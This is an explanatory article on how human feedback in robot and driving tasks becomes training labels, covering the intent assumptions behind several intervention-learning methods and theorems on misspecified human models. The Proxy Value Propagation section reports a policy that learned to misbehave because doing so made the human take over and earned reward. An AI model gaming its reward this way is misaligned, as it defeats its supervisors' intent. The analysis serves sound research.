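# Noisy human-feedback labels and the assumptions about intent behind them

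## How human feedback becomes a training label

In learning from human feedback, a machine-learning system improves its behaviour using signals from a person, such as ratings, corrections or choices between two attempts. Engineers use this approach when they cannot write down a good measure of success in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and cars in city traffic as examples of such cases. Developers also use these methods to train the language models behind chatbots.

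Before a program can train on a person's feedback, someone has to choose a rule that converts it into a target. Every such rule depends on an assumption about what the person meant.

### A car, a track and a person with a remote control

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) worked on a driving task like steering a small car round an indoor track without hitting the boxes on it. Their method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control.

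The program that drives the car is the learner, and the person watching it is the supervisor (called the teacher, expert or labeler in many papers). The car's state at each moment is its position, its speed and what its camera picks up. In each state the car takes an action, here a steering angle. The policy is the rule the learner uses to choose an action in each state, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

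A reward is a number for how good one action in one state is, say +1 for each metre of clear driving and −10 for a collision. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Without discounting, a car that will cover five more metres and then hit a box, ending the run, is already in a state with value 5 − 10 = −5. The value of an action is the expected return if the learner takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

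In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies the reward, but when a policy is trained on human feedback, the reward exists only in the supervisor's head. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) therefore uses two functions. J measures how far the policy falls short of what the supervisor wants, and often nobody can compute it. L is a substitute computed from the supervisor's feedback, and training makes it small. The survey states the assumption that making L small also makes J small, or nearly so. A labelling strategy is a rule for converting feedback signals into the targets used in L. Its intent assumption is whatever must be true of the supervisor for a small L to produce a small J.

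### What a person can signal

A demonstration, in which the supervisor drives a lap herself, provides the most information. Copying her steering makes sense if she drove the way she wants the car to drive, but Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they prefer in a machine.

In an intervention, a person supervising a self-driving car takes over by remote for a few seconds and then hands control back. It is unclear from the takeover alone whether the car erred at the instant the person reached for the remote or some time before, and whether the person's steering was good or just enough to get the car off the wall. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot. Takeovers tended to follow a stretch of stalled progress rather than a single bad action, and the corrective actions were often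 poor. With a robot arm, it can be unclear whether a person's push is feedback at all. Standard controllers treat the push as a disturbance, as Robohub explains, so the arm returns to its old path once the person lets go. The same push could equally be evidence that the path was wrong.

A relative correction, such as "more to the left", gives a direction but no amount, so the labelling strategy has to supply the amount. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Action Labels to Sets* that a correction given to an early policy can also be wrong for a later one, which may already steer further left.

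If an annotator watches two recorded laps and picks the better one, she has made a comparison. It doesn't identify which of several hundred steering actions made the difference, and both laps may have been bad.

People use a thumbs up or down to reward and punish relative to what they expected, according to studies cited in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes trainers whose praise for a good action fades as the learner adopts it, and others who praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later. A program that treats each thumbs up as a fixed reward would interpret the fading praise as a sign that the good action was getting worse.

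Silence can also be treated as feedback, and Spencer and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover this way. But user studies in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* found that trainers use a variety of strategies, with some staying silent when an action is correct and others when it is incorrect. A silent trainer may also have looked away.

Finally, she may send a message after the lap. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* notes that ordinary language feedback includes commands, counterfactuals, encouragement and stated preferences. Even a plain command needs interpretation. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water", which a robot could satisfy by never moving, but a person who wanted no movement would have asked for that. With a chatbot, a follow-up message may be the only signal, and a user who rephrases a question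 may be unhappy with the answer or may have thought of a better question.

Relative signals (nudges, comparisons) generally cost the supervisor less thought than absolute ones, Celemin and colleagues observe, but each carries less information.

### Slips and misreadings

A label can be wrong because the supervisor made a mistake, or because the labelling strategy turned her correct signal into the wrong label. These two kinds of error behave very differently as data accumulates, as an invented example shows.

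On one bend, a driver wants the car to steer 10 degrees left. Her hand is unsteady, so each time she takes over, the recorded angle is equally likely to be too large or too small, with a standard deviation of about 3 degrees. The labelling strategy uses the recorded angle as the exact target. One label is typically off by about 3 degrees, and the average of n labels by about 3/√n degrees.

Now suppose she has noticed that the car turns too little, and exaggerates on purpose, as a tennis coach exaggerates a swing. She aims at 14 degrees in the hope that the car will end up near 10. Her hand is no steadier than before. The labels now scatter around 14, and the expected squared error of their average is 4² + 3²/n. Taking the square root gives the typical error:

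| Takeovers averaged | Slips only | Slips and misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 degrees | 5.0 degrees |
| 9 | 1.0 degree | 4.1 degrees |
| 900 | 0.1 degrees | 4.0 degrees |

More data removes the random noise but not the 4-degree error. That error comes from misspecification, meaning the assumed relation between signal and intent differs from the real one. A strategy that accounted for the exaggeration could remove it using the same recordings.

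Noise can also cause harm. Averaging works if the errors are independent and cancel out, and if the learner actually averages. Li and colleagues show a flexible model instead fitting a sharp peak around each noisy label. The harm also depends on the kind of signal. Celemin and colleagues write that correct demonstrations can outnumber mistaken ones, but one mistaken punishment takes many further signals to undo because a punishment doesn't show which action would have been better.

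A consistent human bias counts as a misreading of the label, even though it originates with the person. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which a learner acquired a behaviour that looked right only from the labelers' camera angle. Each labeler could have reported honestly which clip looked better. The mistake was to treat "looks better from this angle" as "is better", and adding more labelers with the same view would not have corrected it.

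Predicting a supervisor's responses does not necessarily identify what the supervisor intends. Sporring (2026) gives this warning in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of systems that people correct by marking images, and distinguishes the target, the human response and the learner's prediction. A model could predict the supervisor's 14 degrees perfectly without identifying the intended 10.

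### The noisily rational choice model

Many methods rest on the assumption that people usually choose the better option, and go wrong more often when the options are close in value. Jeon and colleagues gave this a general form. A person chooses one option c from a set C. Each option stands for some behaviour, which has a value V(c), and

P(c) = exp(β · V(c)) / (sum of exp(β · V(c′)) over all options c′ in C)

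or, more briefly, P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value). Depending on the signal, V is the return of a whole trajectory or the value of a single action. Researchers call a person who fits the formula noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

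The coefficient β measures how reliably the supervisor's choices follow her values. Suppose lap A is worth 3 to her and lap B is worth 2. With β = 1, she picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so she picks B roughly 27 times in 100. With β = 3, the probability of picking A rises to about 0.95. At β = 0, she is equally likely to pick either lap, and as β grows without limit, her chance of picking B approaches 0.

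β also expresses the scale of those values, and choices alone cannot separate the two. A supervisor with β = 2 who sees a gap of 1 between two laps chooses exactly like one with β = 1 who sees a gap of 2. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers need a calibration task with known values to estimate β. The usual form of the model sets β to 1.

Kaufmann and colleagues give a derivation of the exponential formula that starts with a person who perceives each option's value plus a random error and chooses whichever seems highest. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly. Jeon and colleagues instead derive it as the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) for a person whose choices come, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a smaller β. These derivations make the model convenient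 and not unnatural, but they are not evidence that people behave this way.

The model's reach comes from the freedom to say what the options were and what each one stood for. Jeon and colleagues fill in both for a long series of signals. Applied to the car, some of their entries look like this:

| Signal | Assumed options | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every trajectory she could have driven | the trajectory itself |
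| Comparison | the two laps on the screen | the laps themselves |
| Physical push | every push she could have given | the planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Switching off | switch off, or do nothing | the car stays where it stopped, or carries on as planned |
| Approval | reward or punish | the trajectory just driven, or the one she expected |
| Instruction | every instruction in use | any trajectory that fits the words, all equally likely |

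Researchers still use this approach. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines six kinds of feedback using such a list of options and meanings. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the formula, including β, for demonstrations, comparisons and switching off.

In this model, β accounts for slips but not for errors in the other two columns. Suppose the supervisor switches the car off at the end of every session because the building is closing, and the program counts one choice per session. The program starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that carrying on is worth 1 more than stopping or that it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, switching off has probability 0.27 under the favourable hypothesis and 0.73 under the unfavourable one, so each session multiplies the odds for the unfavourable hypothesis by about 2.7. After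 ten sessions those odds are roughly 22,000 to 1, even if the car drove well throughout. A smaller β would slow this shift but not reverse it.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

### Weaker and stronger assumptions

An obvious response is to assume less. One assumption is weaker than another if it holds in every case where the other holds, and in further cases too. Go back to the bend, where the supervisor wants 10 degrees. The car was steering 2 degrees left, and she took over and steered 14. Here are three readings of that takeover, from strongest to weakest:

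- She wants exactly 14 degrees.
- She wants something within 5 degrees of 14, so between 9 and 19.
- She wants something nearer to 14 than to 2, so anything above 8.

If she wants exactly 14 degrees, the angle she wants is also between 9 and 19, and any angle in that range is above 8. She actually wants 10 degrees, which fits the two looser readings but contradicts the exact one. Li and colleagues place training objectives on a similar scale, from exact targets, the strictest, through sets of acceptable actions to comparisons, the weakest.

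An assumption can be more modest or more realistic than another without being weaker in this sense. Assuming that β equals 1 may sound humbler than assuming that the supervisor never errs, but neither assumption contains the other, because a supervisor who never errs does not fit β = 1. Leaving β open, anywhere from zero to infinity, is weaker than both.

A label must include what the supervisor wants and exclude enough alternatives to teach the learner something, and these requirements conflict. For example, the label "any angle the car can steer" always includes the angle the supervisor wants but teaches the learner nothing. Comparisons have a milder form of this problem. Li and colleagues point out that a policy can rank two actions in the preferred order and still put much of its probability on bad actions, especially when actions have many dimensions.

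Weak labels can make up for this if there are enough of them. Suppose that on another pass the car steers 20 degrees and the supervisor, exaggerating her correction again, steers 4. If 14 and 4 are read as exact targets, they contradict each other. Under the loosest reading, the new takeover means only that she wants an angle below 12. Combined with the earlier takeover, that leaves the angles between 8 and 12, including the 10 she wants. Narrowing the range this way takes a second takeover, which she has to stay at the track to provide.

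## What common losses and labelling rules assume about the human

Papers seldom state their assumptions about intent, but a reader can usually infer them by finding the behaviour that minimises the loss and asking what would have to be true of the supervisor for her to want that behaviour. Most of the well-known rules date from 2018 to 2023, when roboticists were learning to train on brief corrections instead of whole demonstrations. Below, s is a state, a_h is the human's action in that state, a_r is the robot's, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a.

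### The human's action as the exact target

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. Its loss for one recorded step is

L = −log π(a_h | s)

This loss falls only when the policy gives more probability to a_h. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted angle μ(s), the loss is, up to constants, the squared distance (a_h − μ(s))². Training then moves the prediction to the average of the labels. For the driver who wants 10 degrees but deliberately steers 14, a prediction of 11 degrees has a higher loss than a prediction of 14, even though 11 is closer to what she wants.

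A bell curve has one peak. Where a state allows several good actions, such as passing a box on either side, engineers often use an energy-based model instead. It gives every action a number E(s,a), and low energy means high probability. To train it, the program samples some other actions a₁ to a_N and minimises

L = −log [ exp(−E(s,a_h)) / (exp(−E(s,a_h)) + sum of exp(−E(s,a_j)) over the samples) ]

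Training raises the energy of every sampled action relative to the human's. Li and colleagues point out that this penalises valid actions too. If the correct action is 10 degrees but the label is 14, training makes the correct action less likely whenever it is among the samples. The exact-target assumption therefore includes both that the human's action is right and that the alternatives are worse.

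Demonstrations cover only the states the human drives through, so a cloned policy that drifts off course soon reaches states for which it has no labels. DAgger (2011) addressed this by collecting human labels in the states the learner visits. At every step, it chose at random, with weighted odds, whether to execute the human's action or the learner's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this spoils the labels, because a driver whose wheel works only part of the time feels a lag and changes how she steers. In their human-gated version, the driver takes over when she judges the situation unsafe and keeps full control until she hands it back. The method adds only her actions from those stretches to the training set and still trains with the behaviour cloning loss.

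Kelly and colleagues explicitly assume that people give better labels when their control is uninterrupted. In a footnote, they rule out tasks in which a person cannot quickly notice danger and react. Their notation also assumes that the human acts on the full state, while the policy receives only an observation. In their driving task, the observation was seven numbers describing position, heading, speed, lane edges and obstacles. If a driver swerved round a pothole, which none of these numbers describes, her label would be correct, but the policy could not learn when to swerve.

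HG-DAgger leaves the robot's own steps out of the loss, so it doesn't have to assume anything about what it means when the human doesn't intervene. As a result, the new data contain only recoveries. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) objected in *Expert Intervention Learning* that a policy could copy every recovery perfectly and still keep reaching states that require one, because nothing in the loss favours avoiding those states.

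### A nudge of fixed size

An engineer can supply the amount that a nudge lacks by fixing it in advance. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, turned such nudges into targets with a method called D-COACH:

target = a_r + e · h

Here h is −1, 0 or +1 for each action dimension, and e is a constant the engineer chooses. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues call its size arbitrary and set it to 1 in all their experiments. The policy then trains on the target as if the supervisor had demonstrated it.

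Read literally, the formula is correct only if the best action lies exactly e away from what the robot just did. More charitably, the target is a small improvement, and further nudges will close the remaining gap. That reading works while the label is new. In the earlier example of the bend, suppose the supervisor wants 10 degrees, the car starts at 2, and e is 1 degree. She nudges it left eight times, setting targets of 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 10, and the policy reaches each target before the next nudge. The car is then steering at 10 degrees, so she stops. But if the program goes on training on everything in memory, the policy settles at the average of the eight targets, which is 6.5 degrees. Seven of those targets were improvements when she gave them but now pull the steering below the 10 degrees she wants.

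D-COACH limits the damage by dropping the oldest correction for each new one once its memory is full. The memory held 200 corrections for a pole-balancing task and 1,000 for a car-racing game. In the example, a memory of two would keep only the targets 9 and 10, which average 9.5. Li and colleagues call the assumption behind these labels overoptimistic and note that it often forces engineers to keep only recent feedback. Discarding the older feedback loses information that was true in a looser sense, because "further left than 2 degrees" still holds when the car steers 10 degrees.

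A larger e reduces the number of nudges needed but can make the target unreachable. With e at 5 degrees, the car goes from 2 to 7 to 12, then back to 7 after a nudge to the right, and keeps alternating between 7 and 12 without reaching 10.

The racing game added a second assumption, that a trainer who pressed one key wanted to change several controls at once. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues found it helpful to have "left" mean steering left and accelerating less, and "forward" mean accelerating more and braking less. A trainer who pressed left but wanted to hold her speed still got a label that slowed the car.

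### Better than what the robot did

A pairwise label avoids the question of amount. With the Bradley-Terry formula and β = 1, the loss for one correction is

L = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(s,a_h) − V(s,a_r)))) ]

Training reduces this loss by raising the value V of the human's action above that of the robot's. The loss assumes only that the human's action was better. This is true for the driver who exaggerates by steering 14 degrees when the robot steers 2. It would be false if she had steered 20 degrees, because she would have been 10 degrees too far left, while the robot was 8 degrees short.

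Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, built a rule of this family for takeovers. While the human drives, the program also records what the robot would have done. It then fits a value function Q with the labels +1 for her action and −1 for the robot's:

L = (Q(s,a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s,a_r) + 1)²

Multiplied out, this is

L = 2(Q(s,a_r) − Q(s,a_h)) + Q(s,a_h)² + Q(s,a_r)² + 2

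The first term, the pairwise part, rewards a wide gap in the human's favour, and the squares stop the values from growing without limit. The policy always picks the action with the highest value, and no label is higher than +1, so the human's action is again close to a target. Peng and colleagues therefore list stronger assumptions than an ordering, namely that the human always demonstrates desired actions and stays attentive throughout training.

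Most steps in a run have no takeover and hence no label. A second loss term gives them values:

L = (Q(s,a) − γ · max Q(s′,a′))²

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. There is no reward anywhere in this formula. A step that leads to a state whose best action is worth 1 gets the value γ, the step before it γ², and so on. In this way the human's approval spreads backwards along the run. Peng and colleagues justify using the silent steps by saying that a lack of intervention indicates agreement with the human's preferences.

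The robot's last step before a takeover leads to a state in which the human's action has the label +1, so the backward spread pulls the value of that step up towards γ, say 0.99. The −1 labels apply only to what the robot would have done after the human took over, so neither term penalises the drift that made her take over.

Peng and colleagues also explain why they did not simply use the labels as rewards. The robot's overridden action is never carried out, so nobody knows which state it would have led to, and ordinary reinforcement learning needs that next state to use a −1. That leaves only the +1 for steps the human controlled. In a preliminary experiment with this reward, the policy failed to learn the task however much help people gave. Each +1 was defensible as a judgement of the human's driving, but as a reward it encouraged the policy to misbehave, because misbehaving made the human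 take over.

### Sixty silent steps and a takeover

The rules that use timing can be compared on one recorded run, in which the robot drives for 60 steps and the supervisor then takes over for 10. The car may have started drifting towards a box at step 40, making the robot's last 21 steps bad, or it may have driven well until it swerved at step 55, making only the last six bad. The log of who was in control is the same in both cases. HG-DAgger would learn from the 10 human steps and ignore the other 60.

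Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, thought that discarding them was a mistake. Without its own earlier actions in the training set, they argued, a policy can change so much between rounds that it starts making new kinds of error. They were also unusually explicit that the algorithm depends on a view of the person. In their account the human is editing the training data, and different assumptions about how she edits lead to different algorithms. If only her own actions count as her edit, the result is HG-DAgger. If she also lets the robot's unchallenged actions into the data, the result is their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), whose loss is

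L = (π(s_I) − a_I)² + (π(s_R) − a_R)²

with I for human-controlled steps, R for robot-controlled ones, and π(s) for the action that the policy outputs. The program draws equal numbers of each. The extra weight on human steps reflects an assumption about manipulation tasks, that people step in at bottlenecks, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of actions works.

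If the example run were the whole dataset, each human step would count six times as much as a robot step. Mandlekar and colleagues include the robot's actions to keep the new policy near the old one. But the loss has the same form for these actions as for the human's corrections, so both become exact targets. If the drift starts at step 40, the 21 bad steps would carry 17.5 per cent of the total weight, and the policy would learn to drift towards the box while also learning to recover.

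Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, tried to cut the bad part out. Their system, Sirius, sorts steps into four classes: demonstrations, human interventions, ordinary robot steps, and the robot steps just before an intervention. Every step then gets the weight

w = (share the class should have) / (share the class does have)

Interventions should make up half the data, demonstrations should keep their natural share, and ordinary robot steps should fill the rest. Pre-intervention steps should be left out. The pre-intervention class is 15 steps long because Liu and colleagues found that their operator took about 2 seconds to react, and the robot takes roughly 15 actions in that time. At that rate, a reaction time of 3 seconds would require a window of 22 or 23 steps. Each task had a single operator, and Liu and colleagues warn that the results may reflect that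 person's skill and tolerance for risk.

In the example run, 10 of the 70 steps are human and should carry half the total weight, so each gets a weight of 3.5. Steps 46 to 60 get 0, and steps 1 to 45 get about 0.78 each. If the drift began at step 40, six bad steps remain as exact targets, with about 6.7 per cent of the total weight. If the swerve began at step 55, the program discards nine good steps along with all the bad ones, so it has less data but learns nothing false.

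The most recent criticism of both methods is that an unchallenged step can still be poor, even in a successful run. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, therefore discard the robot's old actions as targets but keep the observations. They run later versions of the policy on those observations and accept a new action where the versions agree. Because the versions can agree on the same mistake, each accepted action becomes the centre of a region of acceptable actions. The method assumes that a good action lies somewhere near what the improved robot would do, instead of assuming that the robot was right at the time.

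### Good enough, and bad for a fixed stretch

Silence can support a more modest conclusion than "copy this". In Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the method behind the small car on the indoor track, an unchallenged action only has to be good enough. Spencer and colleagues give each action a cost Q(s,a), where higher is worse, and choose a threshold B. Three conditions turn a run into labels:

- For robot steps well before a takeover, Q(s,a) ≤ B.
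- For robot steps shortly before a takeover, Q(s,a) > B.
- For human steps, Q(s,a_h) is lower than the cost of every other action.

Each broken condition adds a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. For instance, an unchallenged action at cost B + 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.5. The policy picks the action with the lowest cost.

At steps where the supervisor did not intervene, this method assumes only that the robot's action was good enough. This is strictly weaker than IWR's assumption that the action was exactly what she wanted, since an action can be good enough without being the one she wanted. At steps where she took over, the assumption is as strong as in behaviour cloning. The car chose among 64 short planned movements, so the program matched her steering to the nearest one and required it to rank above the other 63.

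Spencer and colleagues describe a supervisor who takes over as soon as the robot leaves the good-enough region. Taken literally, that would make hardly any robot steps bad, but in their experiments they marked the last 15 before a takeover as bad. Sirius uses the same number for a different reason. Spencer and colleagues' car planned 15 steps, or about 3 metres, ahead, and it had usually been planning its way to a bad state for that long before reaching it. They considered the driver's reaction time too short to matter much. Their rule can also mark the first few human steps as bad, since the driver may take over somewhere the car should never be, but they set the number of such steps to zero for a skilled driver.

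In the example run, steps 1 to 45 become good enough and steps 46 to 60 bad. How many of those labels are wrong depends on when the mistake began:

| Mistake began at step | Bad steps marked good enough | Acceptable steps marked bad |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 0 |
| 40 | 6 | 0 |
| 46 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 0 | 9 |
| 60 | 0 | 14 |

The labels are all correct only if the mistake began at step 46. If it began with the swerve at step 55, the nine acceptable steps before it are mislabelled. This does more harm here than in Sirius, which drops those steps from the data, because training pushes their cost above the threshold and the car learns that they were wrong.

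If a supervisor always waits as long as she safely can before intervening, the early part of every mistake is labelled as approved in every run, and more runs only reinforce that label. Spencer and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for EIL, but it concerns how well the policy fits the labels, regardless of who or what set the window.

### One penalty at the moment of takeover

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *RLIF* that detecting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. For example, a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows that something was wrong, but hard braking is a poor example of how to drive. Their method gives the step before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step, human or robot, a reward of 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that avoids takeovers. This reward has the opposite sign to the one that failed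 for Peng and colleagues, so a learner that provokes a rescue is now penalised.

In the example run, step 60 gets −1. There is no window. The discount factor spreads the blame backwards, so that with γ = 0.99, and if every run from that point ended in the same way, the values would be:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| 60 | −1.00 |
| 55 | −0.95 |
| 40 | −0.82 |
| 1 | −0.55 |

The method cannot tell from this run alone whether the trouble was a drift that began at step 40 or a swerve at step 55, because the rewards are identical. Other runs can distinguish the two. If only one run in ten from the starting position ends in a takeover, the value at step 1 shrinks to about −0.06. If almost every run that has started to drift ends in a takeover, the value at step 40 stays near −0.8. Sirius and EIL set the start of the trouble in advance, whereas this learner finds it by comparing runs and so needs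 enough varied ones.

What has to be true is that the supervisor takes over more often when the robot is doing worse. Luo and colleagues write this as a simple model. Let Q_ref be the standard by which she judges. Then

P(takeover) = β if Q_ref(s, her action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

where δ is the gap she tolerates and β, unlike the coefficient in the noisily rational formula, is simply a probability, such as 0.95. The model separates her judgement from her skill. She may recognise bad driving and still drive badly herself.

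Because the 5 per cent chance of an unprovoked takeover applies at every step, a flawless robot would get through 60 steps without interruption only about once in 20 runs. This does little harm if the interruptions fall evenly, since no action can reduce them and none looks worse than another. Takeovers that follow a pattern are harmful because they teach the robot to avoid things it does well. For example, if the supervisor is nervous about one doorway and always takes over there, the robot learns to keep away from it, even if it would have passed through without trouble.

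Luo and colleagues describe their assumption as milder than the usual one, and for many supervisors it will be more realistic. But it is not strictly weaker, because a person who takes over at random moments but then drives perfectly would satisfy HG-DAgger's assumption and violate theirs.

### A probability for every silence

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, go in the opposite direction. They assume more about takeovers and write all of it down as a model that training can fit. Their example is a household robot moving quickly towards a jar on the edge of a counter. A person is likelier to step in if she expects the robot to hit the jar, and likelier if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. She also has to decide before she sees the robot's next move, so she relies on a mental model of what it usually does. In symbols,

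P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s,a_h) − average Q(s,a′) − c)

The average runs over the actions a′ that she expects from the robot. The constant c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero.

If c is 1, she takes over with probability Φ(1), or 0.84, when her action would be worth 2 more than what she expects of the robot, and with probability Φ(−1), or 0.16, when the two are worth the same. Silence is then about five times as likely when the robot is doing fine as when it is doing badly, so it is fair evidence of approval. If c is 3, perhaps because the remote control is awkward, she stays silent with probability 0.84 in the bad case and 0.999 in the good one, so her silence is almost no evidence of approval. None of the other rules accounts for the effort of intervening when interpreting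 silence.

To train the policy, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the human chooses her own actions by the noisily rational formula with β = 1. Differences in value then equal differences in log-probability, so the log of her policy can replace Q. They use the robot's policy in place of hers, and a second network in place of her mental model of the robot. For continuous actions, the loss gives equal weight to two terms. The first compares the predicted probability of a takeover with whether one happened at each step, including steps where she did not intervene. The second is −log π(a_h|s), so this loss also treats her actions during a takeover as exact targets.

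The model treats each step independently. In the example run, suppose the drift from step 40 was mild enough to give a 31 per cent chance of a takeover at each step. Under the model, the probability of 21 silent steps in a row is then about 1 in 2,300. Treating the drift as nearly harmless fits the silence much better, so training can favour that explanation. But the supervisor may have seen the problem at step 40 and waited to see whether the robot would recover. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limitation, along with the assumption that her mental model of the robot is accurate. In their simulations, they also set the effort constant c by tuning it to keep takeovers below 30 per cent of steps, not by measuring anyone's effort, and its value ranged from 3 to 150 across tasks.

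The table sets the assumptions side by side, in each case for a supervisor who wants the task done well.

| Rule | Signal | Label | What must be true of the supervisor | Typical way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, HG-DAgger | Her actions in a demonstration or takeover | Each action as an exact target | Her action is the best one in that state | The policy copies exaggerated or hurried corrections |
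| D-COACH | Direction of a nudge | Robot's action plus a fixed step | The best action lies one step away | Old nudges pull an improved policy back |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Takeover, with both actions on record, and silence | +1 for her action, −1 for the robot's, values spread to other steps | Her action is the better one and shows what she wants; silence means agreement | Steps that led to the takeover escape blame |
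| IWR | Takeover and silence | Her actions and the robot's as exact targets, hers with more weight | Unchallenged actions are worth repeating | The policy rehearses the drift before each takeover |
| Sirius | Takeover and silence | As in IWR, with weight 0 for the last 15 robot steps | She reacts within about 2 seconds | A slow reaction leaves bad steps among the targets |
| EIL | Takeover and silence | Good enough, then bad for 15 steps, then her actions as exact targets | Every mistake begins 15 steps before she acts | Slow mistakes gain approval and sudden ones discredit good driving |
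| RLIF | Moment of takeover | −1 for the step before it, 0 elsewhere | She takes over more often when the robot does worse | The robot avoids places where she takes over out of habit |
| MILE | Takeover or silence at every step, and her actions | A probability of takeover, with her actions as exact targets | She weighs expected gain against effort afresh at each step | Patient waiting counts as approval |

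## Theorems on wrong models of the human

Any rule that turns feedback into labels contains a model of the supervisor, and no such model is exactly true. Researchers have studied mathematically how much a small error in the model can distort the labels, mainly in inverse reinforcement learning. In that setting, a program observes a person's behavior, infers the reward function that best explains it, and trains a policy on that reward, which takes the place of the label.

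Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, set up the problem with two policies. The true policy π*(a|s;θ) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s when the numbers θ fix her reward function. The assumed policy π̃(a|s;θ) is the learner's version of the same thing, usually the noisily rational model. Given n recorded steps, the learner picks the θ that makes them most probable under its own version. This is maximum-likelihood estimation:

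θ̃ = the θ that minimises −(1/n) · (sum of log π̃(a_t|s_t;θ) over the recorded steps)

Her real parameters are θ*, and the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² measures the error in the inferred reward. For the error in the model, Hong and colleagues use the KL divergence:

KL(π*‖π̃) = sum over actions a of π*(a) · log(π*(a) / π̃(a))

This is 0 when the two policies agree. If she turns left at a fork 82 per cent of the time and the model predicts 73 per cent, it is about 0.02. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a unique θ*, which sets aside the separate problem that different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

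### A tiny error that ruins the inference

In their first theorem, they take any task with continuous actions, any recorded dataset and any assumed model of the human, and construct a person who differs from the model by as little as you like in every state. Her most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, yet the learner's estimate of her reward is wrong by an amount comparable to the whole range of possible values.

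Their worked example can be adapted to the car. Steering runs from 0 (hard right) to 1 (hard left), and the reward is highest when the steering equals θ. The dataset is a single action very close to 1, so a learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose the driver actually wants to go hard right, and that drivers who want this are a billion times likelier than the model predicts to choose a value in a strip a trillionth wide, centred on the recorded action. Under the true policy, the recorded action is then overwhelming evidence that θ is close to 0. The KL divergence is still only about 0.01, because the driver would steer into that strip only about 6 times in 10,000.

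The construction is adversarial because it puts the quirk exactly at the actions in the data. The recorded action is at the peak of the driver's probability curve, yet she would almost never take it. If the learner watched her for another thousand steps, she would steer like someone who wants to go right in nearly all of them, and the ordinary model would give nearly the right answer. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

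### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Their second theorem averages over the datasets a person would really produce:

expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · expected KL(π*‖π̃)

The expectation on the right is over the states she visits. Halving the model error halves the upper bound on the squared reward error.

The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For any fixed state and action, the log of the action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)θ². A dataset then has one best-fitting θ, and the fit gets worse at no less than a known rate on either side.

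With unlimited data, the bound follows from two facts. The learner's θ̃ fits her behaviour better than θ* does, but by no more than the KL divergence, which is the entire misfit at θ*. Because of the curvature, moving from θ̃ to θ* worsens the fit by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². Hong and colleagues impose the condition on both policies, but this version of the argument uses only the curvature of the learner's policy.

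In the fork example, turning left is worth 1 more to the driver than turning right. Her β is 1.5, so she turns left 82 per cent of the time, but the learner assumes β = 1 and infers that left is worth 1.5 more. The squared error is 0.25. If the difference in value can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, c is about 0.1 and the bound is about 0.4. If the difference can reach 5, c falls below 0.007 and the bound multiplies the KL divergence by about 300, because someone who almost always takes the better turning reveals little about how much better it is.

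Hong and colleagues describe the condition as natural, since someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. But they also found that it fails in a simple case, a grid of nine cells. From the centre, going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and it is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. If the learner sees the person go up, θ = 1 and θ = 9 explain that move equally well, so a small error in the model can change the estimate from one to the other.

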